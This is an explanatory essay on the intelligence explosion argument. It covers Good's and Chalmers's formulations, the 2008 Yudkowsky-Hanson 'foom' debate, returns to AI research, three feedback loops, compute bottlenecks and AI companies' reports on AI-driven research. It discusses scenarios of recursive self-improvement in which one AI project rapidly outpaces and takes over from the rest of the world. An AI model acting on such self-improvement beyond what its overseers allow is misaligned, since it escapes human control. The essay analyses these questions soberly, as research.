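Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) argued that if people create human-level AI, there is a good chance that vastly superhuman AI will follow through an intelligence explosion. They limited their defence to this claim and set aside several others that people associate with the word "singularity". Salamon (2011), a researcher at the Singularity Institute, had written that the case for a runaway does not rely on Moore's law, on any other model of technological change or on an analogy with evolution.

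If this is right, the argument depends on how much each improvement helps with the next, compared with how much harder the next one is. Charts of past progress can't do much to confirm the argument, and it could hold even if all of them were wrong.

### Good's argument

In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) already expected an "explosion" once people had designed a machine good enough to design a better one. He thought people would hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines, and that the result might be Utopia or the extermination of the human race.

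Six years later he gave the argument its best-known form. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined such a machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The argument then takes four steps:

- People will build an ultraintelligent machine.
- Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine will be better at it than any person.
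- It can therefore design better machines than people can.
- An intelligence explosion will "unquestionably" follow, and human intelligence will be left far behind.

Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, but the missed date doesn't affect his claims about design. Those follow from his definition, because a machine that surpasses people at everything also surpasses them at designing machines.

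The weak point in the argument is the word "unquestionably". If a machine is a better designer than any person, it can improve on the best machine that people could build, which may well be itself. But the argument leaves open how large the improvement will be, how long it will take and whether the next machine can repeat it. If each new machine took twice as long to design as the last and was only 1 per cent better, intelligence would keep rising, but too slowly to count as an explosion.

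### Chalmers's reconstruction

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, restated the argument so that critics could say which part they rejected. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. His three premises are:

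- Equivalence: there will be AI before long.
- Extension: if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
- Amplification: if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Each premise holds only if there are no "defeaters", such as a disaster or a decision not to go ahead. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so his conclusion could be true without anything that Vinge would have called a hard takeoff.

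Chalmers supported equivalence partly by pointing to evolution. It produced human intelligence without foresight, so he argued that people, who can plan, should be able to produce it faster. He supported extension by observing that programmers can improve almost any program. Copying brains is an exception, because a more accurate copy is not more intelligent. But he thought high-speed copies could help researchers find a method that did allow improvement.

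Amplification depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He considered this the most crucial assumption and the most promising one for an opponent to attack. If every generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, the 49th is more than 100 times as intelligent as the starting point. If the gain halves each generation, from 10 per cent to 5, then 2.5 and so on, intelligence never rises more than about 21 per cent above the starting point.

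He thought the thesis plausible because small differences in ability can lead to large differences in what people design. His example was Alan Turing, who designed a computer where an average person would have designed "nothing of importance". But Turing built on other people's mathematics, and engineers had to turn his ideas into working machines, so his intelligence explains only part of the difference.

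Even if the thesis is true, it doesn't make progress speed up. Gains of 10 per cent per generation, with generations of equal length, produce ordinary exponential growth. To get faster growth, Chalmers added that the machines would run on much faster hardware than brains do. If speed also doubled with each generation, as in Yudkowsky's halving series, both speed and intelligence would become infinite within four years. He expected the laws of physics to prevent this, though probably only after machines had far passed the human level.

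Chalmers also showed that the argument works without a general measure of intelligence. It requires one ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and a link between that ability and others that people care about. The link might fail, in which case machines could become ever better at writing programs without becoming much better at science or at making peace.

Apart from objections to the argument itself, he thought the most likely obstacle was that people or machines might choose not to build successors. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the American government would not try to stop such research, for fear that a foreign power would build such machines first.

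### Yudkowsky and Hanson in 2008

In a long series of posts on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in November and December 2008, Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about how suddenly and where a runaway could happen. Both expected machines to transform the economy. They disagreed mainly about whether a single project could leave the rest of the world behind.

Yudkowsky thought a small team might build an AI able to redesign itself, and that each improvement would make it better at finding the next. The AI could then go from modest ability to overwhelming superiority in weeks or even hours, a process he called "foom".

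He took evolution and brains as his main evidence. Human brains are only about three or four times as large as chimpanzee brains and have a similar basic design, yet only humans reshaped the planet. He argued that natural selection had produced this difference without each gain becoming harder to achieve. Smarter brains also did not make natural selection much better at designing brains, whereas an AI would use its gains to become a better designer.

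That is some evidence that returns did not collapse on the way from apes to humans, but we can infer little from it about how hard engineers, or machines, will find further progress. People also owe much of their power to knowledge shared over thousands of generations, which fits Hanson's view better.

Hanson argued from the history of economic growth. Progress had come from many innovations, most of them small, which firms and countries had traded or copied. Even the industrial revolution did not leave Britain, where it began, in control of the world economy. He expected AI developers to exchange improvements in the same way, so the whole economy might speed up sharply without any one project taking over.

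To test Yudkowsky's idea, Robin Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, which claims that its tools improve one another so quickly that it will soon outgrow everyone else, and asked whether a sensible investor would believe it. The nearest real case was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who set out in the 1960s to use computers to improve the work of improving computers. His laboratory's inventions, including the mouse, spread through the industry, but the laboratory did not dominate it. Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools had left the human brain, the most important part of the loop, unchanged.

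The debate ended without agreement. Hanson still found no core argument for such a sudden and local takeover, and distrusted theories untested on past cases. Yudkowsky still held, as he had in 1998, that the human record was a poor guide. So far the industry looks more like Hanson's picture, with several companies of similar ability borrowing one another's ideas. But this doesn't refute Yudkowsky, whose scenario begins only when an AI can do most of the work of improving itself.

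### How much does more research improve the software?

Hanson objected in 1998 that improvements get harder, and Yudkowsky did not deny it. The dispute is therefore about returns to research effort, meaning how much better a technology becomes when the cumulative effort to improve it doubles.

Suppose a company has put 1,000 researcher-years into its AI software, and its AI systems now do all further research, at a rate of 1,000 researcher-years a year. The company buys no more chips, but software that is twice as good does twice as much research on the same chips. Each round lasts until the total research effort since the start has doubled, and the company installs the improved software only at the end of the round.

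The first round takes 1,000 researcher-years of work, or 12 months. If each doubling of effort makes the software three times as good, the systems then do 3,000 researcher-years of work a year, so the second round, which needs 2,000, takes eight months. They then do 9,000 a year, so the third round, which needs 4,000, takes a little over five months.

If each doubling makes the software only one and a half times as good, the second round still needs 2,000 researcher-years, but the systems do only 1,500 a year. That round takes 16 months, and the third takes more than 21.

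| Improvement when effort doubles | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Software after three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 12 months | 8 months | 5.3 months | 27 times as good after 25 months |
| 2 times | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 8 times as good after 36 months |
| 1.5 times | 12 months | 16 months | 21.3 months | 3.4 times as good after 49 months |

When the improvement is more than twofold, the rounds get shorter, and in theory the software becomes infinitely good after a finite time, which is three years in the top row. At exactly twofold, growth is exponential. Below twofold, the software keeps getting better, but its percentage growth rate falls. Progress might still jump when machines first take over from people, and then slow down.

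Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, collected estimates of this number for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Epoch had found that efficiency in several areas of AI doubled between 0.8 and 3.5 times for each doubling of research. Davidson and Tom Houlden adjusted such figures to cover other kinds of software progress and estimated 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

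In the example above, a value of 1.2 gives rounds of 12, 10.4 and 9.1 months, a gentle acceleration. At 0.4, the rounds take 12, 18 and 28 months. At 3.6, they take 12 months, 2 months and 10 days. The central estimate favours a runaway, but the range runs from a steady slowdown to an explosion within about 14.5 months.

Computer chips show that a runaway is possible even when ideas get harder to find. By Bloom and colleagues' figures, research effort doubled about four times while transistor density doubled 21 times. Davidson and colleagues similarly report that computing power per dollar doubled about five times for every doubling of hardware research. If chips rather than people had done that research and built the factories, progress would have accelerated.

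### Three feedback loops

Davidson and colleagues distinguish three loops, though most discussions of a runaway concern only the first. In the software loop, AI improves the methods for training and running AI. In the chip technology loop, it designs better chips and better ways of making them. In the chip production loop, robots build and run the factories. The table gives their estimates, which assume that machines have fully taken over the work and leave out obstacles such as regulation and war.

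| Loop | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates from this loop alone | Chance with the earlier loops added | Possible further gain before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new model | 50% | – | 10¹³ times |
| Chip technology | Many months to get new chips made in quantity | 65% | 75% | 10⁶ times |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | 80% | 90% | 10⁵ times, and 10⁹ times more with all the sun's energy |

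The loop most likely to accelerate, in which robots build more robots, is also the slowest. If robots could build everything needed to make robots, doubling their number would double their output, and any improvement in the robots would make output more than double, as long as raw materials did not run short. But because this loop depends on factories, it can't transform the world in a few weeks. The software loop could move much faster, but it has only an even chance of accelerating.

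The gains in the last column are in effective computing power, which combines the amount of computing with the efficiency of the software. Recent experience suggests that each thousandfold increase brings a leap like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3, so a software runaway might produce about four such leaps before reaching physical limits. Davidson and Houlden gave a probability of about 60 per cent that a software explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about 20 per cent that it would compress more than ten.

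Delays matter more as the rounds get shorter. In the example where the software triples, the fifth round takes less than two and a half months, less time than companies need to train a new model. After that, training has to get faster too, or the machines have to rely on improvements that don't need a new model.

### Are there enough chips for the experiments?

The worked example assumed that better software always does proportionately more research. But AI researchers also have to test their ideas, and experiments use the same scarce chips, so a million researchers might spend most of their time waiting for results. Epoch estimated that in 2024 only about 10 per cent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development went into final training runs, and most of the rest went into experiments.

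Some improvements may also work only on very large models. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimated that better training methods reduced the computing needed for a given result by a factor of 2.5 a year for the largest models, but only 1.5 for small ones. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, illustrate what this could mean with an extreme model:

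capability = computing power × (algorithm quality or computing power, whichever is smaller)

If computing power is 100, raising algorithm quality from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising quality further, to 1,000, adds nothing until the company gets more chips.

In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) accept that slow training and compute-heavy experiments could be obstacles, but think researchers could work around both. More efficient algorithms have reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs, so the same chips can run more of them. Cunningham and colleagues add that researchers may have found methods that suit large models because they kept getting more chips. With a fixed supply, they would have had more reason to look for other methods.

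The first reply works only if experiments on fairly small models are enough. If each new generation of AI needs correspondingly larger experiments, those experiments will use up the savings. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how easily AI companies could replace the computing used for experiments with more researchers, but their results were inconclusive.

Companies could also buy more chips. According to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, the total stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022. Better AI brings in revenue and investment, which pay for the chips to build still better AI. That loop could sustain a runaway even if software alone could not, but only as fast as companies could raise money and build factories and power stations. Opponents can also block construction. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition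 led companies to cancel at least 20 data centre projects in the United States.

### How strong is the feedback now?

People now use "recursive self-improvement" almost as loosely as they once used "Singularity". Some mean any use of AI in AI research, and others mean AI research done without people. Cunningham and colleagues ask when progress would be self-sustaining, meaning it would keep accelerating even if companies stopped adding researchers and chips. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for growth that reaches infinity at a finite date.

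They measure AI capability in points on Epoch's Capabilities Index. Progress sustains its own acceleration if

return to research × research gain per point × points gained from better algorithms > 1

They set the return to research at 1, because the efficiency of algorithms and the resources devoted to improving it both seem to have roughly tripled each year. The last term is about 6.5, so doubling the efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The middle term must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. At that threshold, each extra point makes AI research about 15 per cent more productive, and doubling the efficiency roughly doubles the research effort.

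Cunningham and colleagues could not measure the middle term directly, so they estimated it roughly from reports by Anthropic's engineers. The score rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. At the start of that period, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that it made them four times as productive. Fourfold growth over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, so the researchers conclude that the loops are "not currently strong enough", though they seem to be getting stronger.

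The fourfold figure is probably too high, since it comes from the staff's own impressions. In METR's survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Even a twofold gain would mean only about 4 per cent a point. The gain in research would be smaller still, because research needs more than engineers' work.

Other assumptions give the opposite result. An average over 16 points hides any recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight, each would have added 19 per cent, which is above the threshold. The estimate of 3 for yearly progress in algorithms is also uncertain. Anson Ho of Epoch has put it at 10 when it covers every stage of training, which lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent, below the estimate of 9. Research spending may also be growing faster than they assumed, which would raise the threshold again. The calculation shows what to measure, but the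 data are too poor to establish whether AI research is above the threshold.

Progress might also speed up and then stall. Cunningham and colleagues describe a training process in which AI can improve only one of two parts. If each part uses half the computing power, eliminating one part's share only halves the total. AI may also improve faster at work that computers can easily check, such as programming and mathematics, than at other work. This is Chalmers's worry about programming, expressed in an economic model.

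In a 2026 note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill were more cautious than the headline result suggests. They did not find the evidence for any of these bottlenecks overwhelming, and could not rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration". In a 2025 METR survey, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that the growth of effective computing power would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster (someone with a strong record of prediction) gave 8 per cent.

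### What the AI companies report

AI already does a large share of the programming at the companies that build it. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote 80 per cent of its code, up from less than 5 per cent before the company previewed its programming tool, Claude Code. Its engineers also completed about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. More code does not necessarily mean more research, and an AI that writes quickly may write more lines than it needs.

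Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic tested judgement, which is closer to research itself, by comparing human researchers with Claude models at making decisions in AI research. Claude Mythos Preview beat the human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for the models released in 2025.

OpenAI's figures mostly show how much AI its researchers use. In July 2026 it reported that the share of its research computing devoted to AI programming had grown a hundredfold in six months. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, reproduced an OpenAI chart of the daily cost of AI for a typical researcher. The cost rose from almost nothing in February to about 150 dollars in June and about 600 by late August. He guessed that the last jump came when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. Companies presumably spend this money because they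 think it helps, but the spending doesn't measure research output.

These figures are compatible with Anthropic's finding that its own pace of progress has not undergone a sustained doubling. If AI speeds up half the work eightfold and leaves the other half unchanged, the whole job takes 56 per cent of the original time, a speed-up of less than twofold. The slower half could easily consist of waiting for experiments and deciding what to try next.

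A more direct test would randomly assign researchers a newer or older model and compare how much they achieved. Cunningham and colleagues have asked AI companies for such experiments, and for figures on how they divide their research spending between people, experiments and AI. Without this evidence, outsiders have to infer the strength of the feedback loop from surveys of people who work in it.
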